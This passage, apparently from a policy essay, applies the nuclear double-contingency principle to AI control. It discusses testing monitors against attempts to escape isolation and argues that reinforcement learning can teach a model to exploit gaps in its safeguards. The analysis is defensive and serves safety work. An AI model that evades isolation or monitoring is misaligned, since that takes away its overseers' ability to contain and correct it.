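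The guidelines also give several senior people, including the heads of research and safety, a veto over each run. These vetoes protect against one manager rushing a decision, but they are not independent checks on the facts if everyone reads the same safety case, based on the same tests. The NRC staff rejected a similar arrangement in which two operators sampled one tank and sent both samples to the same instrument.

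A developer would have to test the safeguards together to get evidence that they are independent. It could collect attempts that had beaten the isolation and see how many the monitor caught. To be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of these, the developer would need about 300 such escapes with no misses. It would also have to repeat the test for each more capable model, since a new ability might defeat both safeguards. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, which could supply such attempts.

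Even that test assumes that the escapes resemble future ones. Double contingency was written for accidents, such as a leaking valve or a tired operator's mistake, in which no one is trying to get around the second control. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a higher score, so if a gap in the safeguards leads to reward, training can make a model more likely to use it, and two failures that would be rare as accidents are then no longer rare. This strengthens the case for the NRC staff's preference for controls on two different parameters. A cluster with no physical connection to the internet, combined with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, comes closer to meeting that preference than two monitors built from the same model.
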